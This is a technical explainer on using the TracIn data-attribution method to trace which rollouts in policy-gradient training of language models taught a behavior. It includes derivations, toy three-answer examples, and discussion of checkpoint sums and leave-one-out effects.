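# Using TracIn to Trace Behavior Learned in Policy-Gradient Training

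## Background: policy-gradient training and the TracIn method

TracIn estimates how much each training example contributed to what a trained model does. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes with each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. If the gradients of the error on a training example and on a test example point in similar directions, a training step on the first also lowers the error on the second. TracIn adds up this overlap over the course of training.

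Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs rather than on labeled examples. Some procedure gives each output a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. Models sometimes learn habits that nobody intended, and it is then natural to ask which of the sampled outputs caused them.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The investigators compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, stood out because it was higher for the creature outputs in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

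This search was easier because the habit had a keyword and one reward signal accounted for much of it. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common in samples without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. A list of outputs that contain "goblin" cannot show which of them changed the model's behavior when the prompt was absent. A habit like flattery doesn't even have a keyword to search for. An attribution method would sort the outputs by their effect on the model's parameters, whatever words they contain.

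Researchers have only recently begun to study the general problem of where behavior learned in reinforcement learning comes from. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) examines why some traits become more common during training and which training pressures drive the change. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) instead examines individual outputs, the level at which TracIn operates.

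### Policy-gradient training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and therefore to every possible response. The model's probability distribution over responses to a given prompt is called a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is all the model's parameters. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training, along with its prompt and reward. The same notation is used for robots and game-playing agents, with actions $a$ taken in states $s$.

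Training aims to raise the expected reward. For a prompt $x$, with $R(x,y)$ the reward of response $y$, this is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

We can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over samples, without differentiating the reward, which may come from a human grader or a suite of software tests.

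Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. If every response to a prompt gets a reward between 90 and 100, every response gets a strong push upward, and only the small differences between the pushes show which responses are better. Algorithms therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. This does not change the expected gradient, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own outputs is the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. A rollout's reward minus the baseline is its *advantage*, $A$.

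The usual estimator, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is the batch average of advantage times the gradient of the log-probability. For $N$ rollouts,

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Schulman and colleagues write the average over single actions, each with its own advantage. When all the tokens in a language model's response share one advantage, their terms add up to the form above, apart from differences in how responses of different lengths are averaged. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the rollout's *plain gradient*, the direction that increases the response's probability fastest. The update multiplies this gradient by the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses its direction.

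Responses that lack a behavior can still make a policy more likely to produce it, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose a policy shows the behavior with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $p$ is currently 0.2. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p=0.8$ for a response that shows the behavior and $-p=-0.2$ for one that does not. If the behavior earns a reward of 1, its absence earns 0, and the baseline is the expected reward of 0.2, then the advantages are 0.8 and $-0.2$. Multiplying each gradient by its advantage gives contributions to the policy gradient of 0.64 and 0.04. Both are positive, so penalizing a response for lacking the behavior also makes the behavior more likely. Each response without the behavior contributes little, but these responses are four times as common, so a search limited to rollouts that contain the behavior would miss a fifth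 of the expected gradient.

By the same arithmetic, the expected push, $p(1-p)$, is zero when $p=0$. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the corresponding pattern in training runs on small language models. Each prompt-action pair either had a trait or lacked it, and reward depended on a hidden quality correlated with the trait. Traits with a positive correlation spread and traits with a negative one declined, but a trait's frequency could not change where no available action displayed it. So if a behavior spread through direct reward, some rollouts must have shown it.

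Policy-gradient training alternates between sampling rollouts and updating the policy. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call each cycle a *round* in *A Snapshot of Influence*, the first study of data attribution for this kind of training. In round $k$, the current policy fills a buffer with rollouts. The algorithm estimates their advantages, then updates the parameters from $\theta^{(k)}$ to $\theta^{(k+1)}$ in a series of optimization steps on minibatches from the buffer. The new policy then generates the rollouts for the next buffer.

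Most attribution experiments in this setting use proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO takes several passes over each buffer and uses a clipped objective to discourage large policy changes within a round. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second model to predict rewards.

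### Deriving TracIn for a fixed dataset

The 2020 derivation of TracIn assumes a training set $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that is complete before training starts, and a loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ that measures the model's error on an example $z$. It involves no policy and no sampling. The "test example" $z'$ is any example whose prediction we want to explain. In the simplest case, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one training example $z_t$ at step $t$ and moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$.

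Pruthi and colleagues begin with an idealized influence. They watch the test loss during training and credit each change in it to the example in use at that step:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(\theta_t,z')-\ell(\theta_{t+1},z')\big].$$

A positive value means the test loss fell, on balance, at the steps that used $z$. Pruthi and colleagues call an example a proponent of the prediction if its value is positive and an opponent if its value is negative.

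Their first lemma follows almost at once. Every step belongs to exactly one training example, so adding the influences of all the examples adds the loss changes of all the steps. The intermediate losses cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,z')=\ell(\theta_0,z')-\ell(\theta_T,z').$$

The influences add up to the total change in test loss between the start and end of training. Pruthi and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points as the integral of its gradient along a path between them.

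Suppose a model outputs the single number $\theta$ whatever its input, and its loss on an example labeled $y$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The test example has label 1, $\theta$ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The model trains for one step each on three examples labeled 1, 1 and $-1$, in that order, which moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, then to 0.071. The three influences are 0.0950, 0.0770 and $-0.1035$, and their sum, 0.0685, is the fall in test loss from 0.5 to 0.4315. The first two examples are identical, but the second has less influence only because the first had already moved $\theta$ closer to 1.

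In this form the method is of little practical use. One would have to choose the test example before training and evaluate its loss after every step. So the next move is to replace the loss change with a first-order approximation, which is accurate when steps are small:

$$\ell(\theta_{t+1},z')\approx\ell(\theta_t,z')+\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

Under SGD the parameter change is $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta_t\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Substituting it gives

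$$\ell(\theta_t,z')-\ell(\theta_{t+1},z')\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z_t),$$

with an error of order $\eta_t^2$. At the first step of the toy model both gradients equal $-1$, so the approximation is 0.1 against a true fall of 0.095. The substitution is also where the derivation depends on plain SGD, and an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step, calls for a different formula.

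The approximation also solves the problem of batches. Real training steps average the gradients of many examples, and the idealized definition offers no obvious way to divide one loss change among them. Equal shares would be a poor choice, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, since the examples that helped and the examples that hurt would all get the same score. But a dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. In a batch $B_t$ of $b$ examples, each one's part separates out, divided by the batch size:

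$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\frac1b\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z).$$

These steps work for any differentiable function of the parameters, not just the loss on a test example, because that function's gradient can replace the loss gradient. Hu and colleagues restate TracIn for an arbitrary function $f(\theta)$, called the *target*. A target can be the log-probability of a particular response, and this generality lets the method be used in reinforcement learning.

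### The checkpoint version

The formula still needs the parameters at every step. Training runs usually save *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters at intervals, so Pruthi and colleagues define a practical version, TracInCP, on $k$ of those:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z').$$

Here $\theta_{t_i}$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the step size in the interval before it. The derivation assumes that the step size is constant within each interval and that training visits each example exactly once per interval. Saving a checkpoint after each full pass through the data satisfies the second assumption. The parameters at the moment of each visit are not available, so the method uses the first checkpoint after the visit instead. Pruthi and colleagues need the visited-once assumption only for an approximate form of their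 lemma to hold, and they consider the score useful without it.

To see how much error the approximations introduce, we can drop the example labeled $-1$ from the toy model and train alternately on the two identical examples until $\theta$ reaches 1 and the test loss has fallen from 0.5 to zero.

| Version | First copy | Second copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized influence | 0.276 | 0.224 | 0.500 |
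| First-order TracIn | 0.291 | 0.236 | 0.526 |
| TracInCP, one checkpoint after each pass | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.382 |

In this example, the first-order sum is about 5% too high because the gradient shrinks during each step and the formula uses its value at the start of the step. TracInCP is about 24% too low because it uses gradients from the end of the pass, when they have already shrunk. A smaller step size would reduce the TracInCP error.

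One clear advantage of TracInCP is that it gives two copies of an example the same score, which Hammoudeh and Lowd emphasize. Under the idealized definition, identical examples can get scores that differ by orders of magnitude just because they landed in different batches. TracInCP evaluates every example at every checkpoint, so it comes closer to an average over the orders in which training might have visited the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that it routinely outperforms the step-by-step version on many tasks.

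Pruthi and colleagues note that the TracInCP formula also approximates the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each of the checkpoints. Under this interpretation, we can score an example that was never in the training set, with the caveat that it had no part in producing the checkpoints.

When training makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset, the two readings agree closely enough that the choice between them hardly matters. They differ in reinforcement learning, because each rollout belongs to one round and the algorithm then trains on newer ones. A sum over all the run's checkpoints would credit a rollout with updates from rounds that never used it. That sum may still be informative, but it describes a hypothetical run. Only the terms from the rollout's own round describe the training that took place.

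### The original tests

Pruthi and colleagues checked the first-order Taylor approximation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a small network of 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence for the approximation in that network. But each comparison covers the update from a whole batch, so it does not test how well the formula divides a batch's effect among its examples.

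The better-known test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pruthi and colleagues first trained an image classifier on the correct labels. They then relabeled 10% of the training images with the wrong class that this classifier scored highest, and trained again on the corrupted data. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. To find the bad labels, they ranked the training images by self-influence, the score an example gets when it is also used as the test example. A mislabeled image tends to be an outlier that lowers its own loss when the model trains on it, so it should rank high.

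TracInCP, computed on the network's last layer at every 30th checkpoint, placed more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the top 20% of the ranking, where a random ranking would have placed 20% of them. The two comparison methods placed under 50% there: influence functions, which use second derivatives to estimate the effect of dropping an example, and representer points, which split a prediction into contributions from the training examples at the last layer. Correcting the labels found with TracInCP also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other methods.

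The result is real, but it bears less on behavior tracing than the numbers suggest. When the training and test examples are the same, the dot product is a gradient's product with itself, and the score reduces to

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\|\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\|^2.$$

The CIFAR-10 test ranks training examples by gradient size, without using a separate target or the gradient's direction. Finding which rollouts taught a model to mention goblins depends entirely on the direction. The test shows that large gradients identify bad labels, but its result would have been the same if the dot product between two *different* examples carried no information.

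The 2020 evidence for TracIn's scores between different examples consists of sample results. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the top proponents of a test image mostly shared its label, and the opponents of a correctly classified church included castles. These results look sensible, but to get clear ones, Pruthi and colleagues filtered out training examples that the model misclassified, in both the image and text experiments. Misclassified examples have large gradients, so they appear as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat this as a general weakness of gradient-based estimators, because a training example with a large enough gradient can outrank one whose gradient aligns much better with the test example's.

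Among the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images ranked near the top, there were more deer and frogs when TracIn used the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks when it used the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the model learned different classes at different times. This matters for anyone with only a few checkpoints, because a behavior that a policy learns early could similarly leave little trace in the gradients of a late checkpoint.

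### Shares of a change and leave-one-out effects

Many people who hear that a rollout "taught" a behavior will take it to mean that without the rollout the behavior would not be there. That is a claim about a different quantity. The *leave-one-out effect* of an example is the change in the target at the end of training if one had removed the example and rerun the training. With test loss as the target, Hammoudeh and Lowd write it as

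$$\mathcal I_{\text{LOO}}(z_i,z')=\ell\big(\theta_T^{\setminus z_i},z'\big)-\ell\big(\theta_T,z'\big),$$

where $\theta_T^{\setminus z_i}$ are the final parameters of a run without $z_i$. They call TracIn's perspective "orthogonal" to this one. Leave-one-out compares two training sets at the end of training, whereas TracIn keeps the training set as it was and divides up the change over time.

Leave-one-out effects and idealized influence can differ widely when training examples are duplicated. In the toy model with two identical examples, the parameter still reaches 1 if either one is deleted and training continues until the loss stops falling, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Yet the two copies produced the entire fall in test loss, which idealized influence divides between them as 0.276 and 0.224. Pruthi and colleagues use copies and near copies to argue that the leave-one-out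 counterfactual is the inferior measure.

That seems too strong, since it depends on what one wants to know. An engineer who plans to delete one example and retrain should expect no improvement, so zero is the right forecast. But a zero for every example is useless to someone asking where a behavior came from. This problem is likely to be common in reinforcement learning, where a policy that consistently behaves one way will produce many near copies of the same response, none of which is needed on its own.

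Removing a whole group of rollouts avoids this difficulty. Nautiyal planted a behavior in a small language model by giving bonus rewards to rollouts that contained a nonsense word, then retrained without those rollouts. The behavior became 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent on all three random seeds, while removing an equal number of random rollouts changed nothing. But this approach requires knowing which group to remove, which is what one would like an attribution method to find.

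The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the toy model takes one step on an example labeled 1 and then trains for a long time on examples labeled $-1$. The parameter ends at $-1$ with or without the first step, but the first example still has a TracIn influence of 0.095 because TracIn counts a change when it happens, whether or not it lasts.

The difference in the formulas can be slight. HyDRA, an estimator that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, approximates the leave-one-out effect by following an example's contribution through the rest of training. Its fast form ignores the curvature of the loss. Without weight decay, this form is the same sum as TracIn, except that every term uses the test gradient from the end of training. For the two copies in the toy model, that final gradient is zero, so HyDRA gives both a score of zero, in agreement with deletion.

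Measuring leave-one-out effects one example at a time is impractical for a large model. Each example would require several training runs, because two runs on the same data already differ by chance. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models. Estimators were developed to avoid this retraining. Researchers often judge them, including TracIn, by how well they predict the effect of removing data, although the 2020 derivation of TracIn doesn't guarantee that it predicts this.

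For reinforcement learning, *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a single occurrence of a sample in one minibatch. The effect is measured by removing that occurrence, replaying the rest of training, and subtracting the original final value of the target from the new one. If the target rises with the behavior, a negative result means the sample promoted the behavior. The replay includes changes in later sampling. Deleting an example from a fixed dataset leaves the other examples unchanged, whereas here a slightly different policy samples the next buffer, so the rerun trains on different rollouts from that point on. Hu and colleagues call this a circular dependency between data and model, and it breaks the 2020 derivation's assumption of a fixed dataset.

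## The TracIn score of a single rollout

Once the policy has filled its buffer, the rollouts stay the same until the round ends. Within a round, then, there is no circular dependency between data and policy, and the updates resemble ordinary training on a small dataset. Hu and colleagues therefore apply TracIn one round at a time, measuring how each item in the buffer contributed to the move from $\theta^{(k)}$ to $\theta^{(k+1)}$ but not how it affected later buffers.

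### Deriving the score

TracIn needs a loss for each training example. For a rollout $z_i$ with prompt $x_i$, response $y_i$ and advantage $A_i$, the simplest loss with the right gradient is

$$\ell(\theta,z_i)=-A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The algorithm computes $A_i$ before the update and treats it as a constant when differentiating. If $g_i(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the rollout's plain gradient, the gradient of this loss is $-A_i\,g_i(\theta)$. A step of SGD on a minibatch $B_t$ of $b$ rollouts is then

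$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}A_i\,g_i(\theta_t).$$

To first order, the change in a target $f$ is the dot product of its gradient with this parameter change:

$$f(\theta_{t+1})-f(\theta_t)\approx\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}A_i\;g_i(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_t).$$

Every rollout in the minibatch has its own term. Adding up one rollout's terms over all the updates that used it gives its score:

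$$S_i(f)=\sum_{t:\,i\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,A_i\;g_i(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_t).$$

Unlike the supervised version, which measures a fall in loss, this score measures a rise in the target, so a positive score means that the rollout's updates made the behavior more likely.

Published versions differ in their constants. Hu and colleagues leave out both the learning rate and the batch size, while Liu and colleagues keep the learning rate when they restate the score. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) uses scores to discard responses before each PPO update. It multiplies two loss gradients, so the two minus signs cancel. These differences don't affect a ranking within a round if the learning rate and batch size are constant. But comparing rounds under a decaying learning rate requires $\eta_t$, and predicting the size of the change requires both the learning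 rate and the batch size.

A rollout with an advantage of zero has a score of zero, whatever it contains. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) excludes such rollouts from its gradient analysis because they contribute no gradient. If every response to a prompt mentions goblins and they all earn the same reward, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. None of them pushed the policy toward or away from goblins in that round, although a keyword search would return them all.

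Because the advantage is a multiplier, one can compute the dot product with the plain gradient once and apply the advantage afterwards, as Nautiyal does with compressed gradients. Keeping the two factors separate also makes the scores easier to interpret, because a high score may come from a close resemblance to the target behavior or from a weak resemblance combined with an unusually large advantage.

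The plain gradient has to match what the training code does. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rollout's gradient in GRPO as its advantage times the *average* of its token gradients. Using the sum instead would give a 1,000-token response ten times too much weight relative to a 100-token one. Nautiyal guards against such mismatches by sharing a single loss function between the training and attribution code. In PPO, a second model usually supplies a separate advantage for each token. The product $A_i\,g_i$ then becomes a sum of token gradients, each multiplied by its own advantage, and no single number can represent the rollout's reward.

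The derivation also assumes plain SGD and a probability ratio of 1, which holds at the first update after sampling. Clipping and KL penalties change the multiplier.

### A policy over three answers

The score is easy to check by hand on a policy that chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy's parameters are three *logits*, the numbers $z_k$ that the softmax function turns into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The target is the log-probability of answer three.

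The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with a 1 in that answer's position, minus the vector of probabilities. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) derives the same expression for the tokens in a GRPO update. Here the plain gradients are:

- answer one: $(0.5,\,-0.3,\,-0.2)$
- answer two: $(-0.5,\,0.7,\,-0.2)$
- answer three: $(-0.5,\,-0.3,\,0.8)$, which is also the target's gradient

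The dot products with the target's gradient are $-0.32$, $-0.12$ and $0.98$. We assume an advantage of 1 for a rewarded answer and $-1$ for a punished one, a learning rate of 0.1, and one rollout per update.

| Update | Advantage times dot product | Predicted change in target | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answer three | 0.98 | 0.0980 | 0.0967 |
| Punish answer three | −0.98 | −0.0980 | −0.0992 |
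| Reward answer one | −0.32 | −0.0320 | −0.0327 |
| Punish answer one | 0.32 | 0.0320 | 0.0313 |
| Punish answer two | 0.12 | 0.0120 | 0.0106 |

Rewarding answer three should raise its log-probability by 0.098 and actually raises it by 0.0967, an error of about 1%. The relative error is larger for punishing answer two, because the change is small but the neglected second-order term is not.

The scores in a minibatch add up to approximately the change in the target, as the derivation implies. If answer three is rewarded and the other two are punished in one minibatch, each score is a third of its value in the table (0.0327, 0.0107 and 0.0040). The scores sum to 0.0473, and the actual increase in the target is 0.0470.

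### The four sign cases

The sign of a rollout's score depends on whether its advantage is positive or negative and whether its plain gradient points toward the target's gradient or away from it. Rewarding a response that resembles the behavior promotes the behavior, and punishing such a response suppresses it. Rewarding a competing response also suppresses the behavior, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1.

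By the same logic, penalizing an alternative action can promote the target behavior. Hu and colleagues see this in control tasks. When they take a particular action as the target, the highest-scoring records early in training are those of the target action with a positive advantage and those of alternative actions with a negative advantage.

In the background section's two-outcome example, all the probability that one outcome loses goes to the other. With three or more outcomes, however, the update also determines how the others share it. Penalizing an answer raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves for language-model tokens. In the three-answer example, penalizing answer two therefore mostly raises the probability of answer one, from 0.5 to 0.521, while that of answer three rises only from 0.2 to 0.202.

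In this simple policy the exact condition is short. Punishing answer $i$ raises the log-probability of answer $j$ when

$$p_i+p_j>\sum_k p_k^2.$$

The right-hand side is 0.38 in the example, and both punished alternatives meet the condition. For a more confident policy, with probabilities 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.815, far above $0.06+0.04$. Punishing answer two now *lowers* the log-probability of answer three, by 0.0725 at the same learning rate. Answer three's probability drops from 0.04 to 0.037, while answer one's rises from 0.9 to 0.912.

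*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. The most likely output gains probability while other outputs lose it, and the effect is stronger when the punished output was less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning of language models, where it makes the output distribution sharper and less diverse. A punished rollout without the behavior therefore didn't necessarily help to teach it. If the behavior is rare and the policy is confident, punishing another rare response may well have made the behavior less likely. The sign of the dot product shows which happened in each case.

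The promoting case can still be important in practice. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on mathematics problems using only their incorrect responses, each with a reward of $-1$. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 94.0% of a standard test set on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% for the same model trained by GRPO on both correct and incorrect responses. All the rollouts that made correct answers more likely in that run were therefore incorrect responses.

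Zhu and colleagues explain the result by the same proportional redistribution, in which punishment moves probability toward answers that are already plausible under the model. This model had many such answers, since it scored 94.5% in a different prompting mode. The result would be less likely for a behavior that the starting policy gives almost no probability.

A punished response can also do harm by resembling the target in part. A language model's parameters are weights shared across contexts, so the gradients of two different responses can overlap. The last layer shows how. It is a matrix $W$ that turns an internal vector $h$, computed from the context, into logits $z=Wh$. For two tokens $i$ and $j$ in contexts with internal vectors $h$ and $h'$ and probability vectors $p$ and $p'$, the dot product of their gradients with respect to $W$ is

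$$\big[(e_i-p)\cdot(e_j-p')\big]\,(h\cdot h'),$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The bracket is the quantity from the three-answer example, and the second factor scales it by how similar the contexts are. The same word in two unrelated contexts may therefore have almost no influence on itself.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses a measure with a similar form to find which tokens in incorrect responses make correct responses less likely when they are penalized. Many of the tokens with the highest values, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection", were part of sound steps in solutions that went wrong elsewhere. If the target is a correct response, an incorrect response that shares most of its reasoning could easily have a negative TracIn score.

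### Three ways to sum over checkpoints

Because a rollout belongs to a single round, "summing over checkpoints" can refer to three different calculations.

The score derived above sums over **the updates that used the rollout**. If the algorithm makes one pass over each buffer, the sum has a single term. Shu and colleagues' PPO runs make two passes, so each retained response takes part in two updates. To save computation, Hu and colleagues also use a version that takes the dot product only once, at the round's starting parameters $\theta^{(k)}$. Shu and colleagues also take one dot product, at the current policy. They compute it before the update, so their score predicts the response's effect rather than measuring it afterward.

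**All the saved checkpoints.** Applied literally, the checkpoint formula from the background section re-scores each rollout at policies from the entire run:

$$S_i^{\text{CP}}(f)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\eta_c\,A_i\;g_i(\theta_c)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_c).$$

Some of those policies predate the rollout, while others came long after it and would rarely have produced it. Under Pruthi and colleagues' hypothetical reading, the sum describes a run that repeatedly trains the policy on old responses, using advantages computed for an earlier policy.

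The three-answer policy shows how misleading this can be. Suppose answer three earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the baseline is the expected reward. The advantages start at 0.8 for answer three and $-0.2$ for answer one. Training succeeds, and a later checkpoint assigns the three answers probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92. The table gives the advantage times the dot product, before multiplying by the learning rate.

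| Rollout | In its own round | Later checkpoint, old advantage | Later checkpoint, new advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer three | 0.784 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Answer one | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.111 |

The answer-three rollout contributed twelve times as much as the answer-one rollout in the round that used them. It ranks below the answer-one rollout at the later checkpoint because a policy that already chooses answer three 92% of the time changes little when trained on it again. The outdated advantages also affect the ranking. With a baseline of 0.92, answer three would now have an advantage of 0.08, and answer one would have $-0.92$.

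Unlikely responses also have large gradients. The squared length of answer one's plain gradient is 0.38 in its own round and 1.75 at the later checkpoint. Full-length responses can become unlikely quickly. If the probability of each token falls by 1%, a 500-token response becomes about 150 times less probable. A sum over all checkpoints may therefore give extra weight to responses the policy has stopped producing.

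Scoring new responses sampled from a saved checkpoint avoids part of this problem. Nautiyal did this for the per-rollout analysis because the training logs stored hashes of the responses (short codes computed from the text) instead of the responses themselves. The policy would have produced the new responses, but none of them were used in training. We can therefore use their scores to learn what kind of response would have promoted the behavior at that point, but not to identify which original rollout did.

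**Totals by step or prompt.** The scores of different rollouts can be added together, even across rounds, with each rollout evaluated at the updates that used it. The total for a step covers all the rollouts in its minibatch. The total for a prompt covers every response to it, in every round where it appeared. Unlike a rollout, a prompt recurs across rounds, so its total is the closest counterpart to the original TracIn score of a supervised example. Scores can also be totaled by reward signal, which is where OpenAI found the source of its goblins.

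### Which sums add up to the total change

As in Pruthi and colleagues' lemma, the scores of all the rollouts, each summed over its own updates, add up to the total change in the target between the start and end of training, apart from the error of the first-order approximation. This also holds for totals by step or prompt, which only regroup the same terms. If each rollout's score is instead summed over all saved checkpoints, the scores no longer add up to the total change.

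Rollout scores add up to approximately the total change in the target if each rollout is scored only at the checkpoint that starts its own round. For example, in a run of two rounds with one rollout each and a learning rate of 0.1, the first round rewards answer three with an advantage of 1, and the second punishes answer one with an advantage of $-1$. The target rises by 0.129 in total, and the two scores, 0.098 and 0.033, add up to 0.131. Scoring both rollouts at both checkpoints gives 0.256, about twice the true change. With a thousand rounds and a checkpoint for each, scoring every rollout at every checkpoint would count each rollout a thousand times.

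The total must also include the contributions of any other terms in the training loss, such as a KL penalty or a bonus for varied outputs. The target must also stay the same throughout the run. One of Hu and colleagues' targets, a stand-in for expected return, uses actions sampled from the policy at the start of each round, so it changes from round to round. Its scores are comparable within a round, but their sum across rounds doesn't measure the change in any single quantity.

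### What "respects training order" means

A rollout's TracIn score accounts for how earlier updates changed the parameters, but not for how the rollout affects later updates. It therefore captures only part of the training process, even though people often recommend TracIn over older methods because it follows that process. Each term in the score uses the parameters at the time of the update, so identical rollouts can have different scores at different times. In the two-round run, rewarding answer three contributes 0.098 in the first round, but the same rollout with the same advantage would contribute 0.093 in the second.

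The score does not account for how later updates change the effect of an earlier one. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that changing the loss at one step also changes the parameters from which every later step starts, but TracIn represents the change with a single term. They also note that the order of the terms makes no difference because TracIn's formula is a sum. The terms themselves, however, would have different values if training had taken its steps in a different order.

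A method that does follow later updates has to carry each contribution through them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the effect of removing an example $z$ from step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. Written for a target $f$, with the sign chosen so that a positive value means the example raised the target, the estimate is

$$-\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z).$$

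$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $k$. The matrix for each later step can shrink, enlarge or rotate the original parameter change. Replacing all of these matrices with the identity, and taking the target's gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end, gives the TracIn term. This formula still keeps the later training data fixed, so for reinforcement learning it leaves out any effect on later sampling.

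Following a rollout's effect through later steps introduces error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of this kind with actual removal and retraining, and found that the error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. On a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.79 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but only 0.21 at $10^{-3}$, even with a version adapted to the optimizer. A TracIn term is easier to estimate well because its linear approximation has to hold for just one step, but it covers only the immediate effect of that step.

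### Tokens, rollouts, groups and steps

Dot products can be split and added, so the same calculation can score tokens, rollouts, groups of rollouts or whole training steps. Hu and colleagues score single state-action records in control tasks, and whole prompt-response pairs when they train a language model. Liu and colleagues assign a value to each occurrence of a sample in a minibatch, so a sample used twice in training has two values.

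For a GRPO response of $T_i$ tokens, a single update's contribution divides into token scores:

$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{A_i}{T_i}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,\tau}\mid x_i,y_{i,<\tau})\cdot\nabla f(\theta_t).$$

All the tokens in a rollout have the same multiplier $A_i/T_i$. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the reward depends only on the finished output and later rewards are not discounted. Even if one good step in the middle earned the reward, the update reinforces the preamble and the filler just as strongly. Token scores can thus show which part of a response pushed the policy toward the behavior, but not which part earned the reward.

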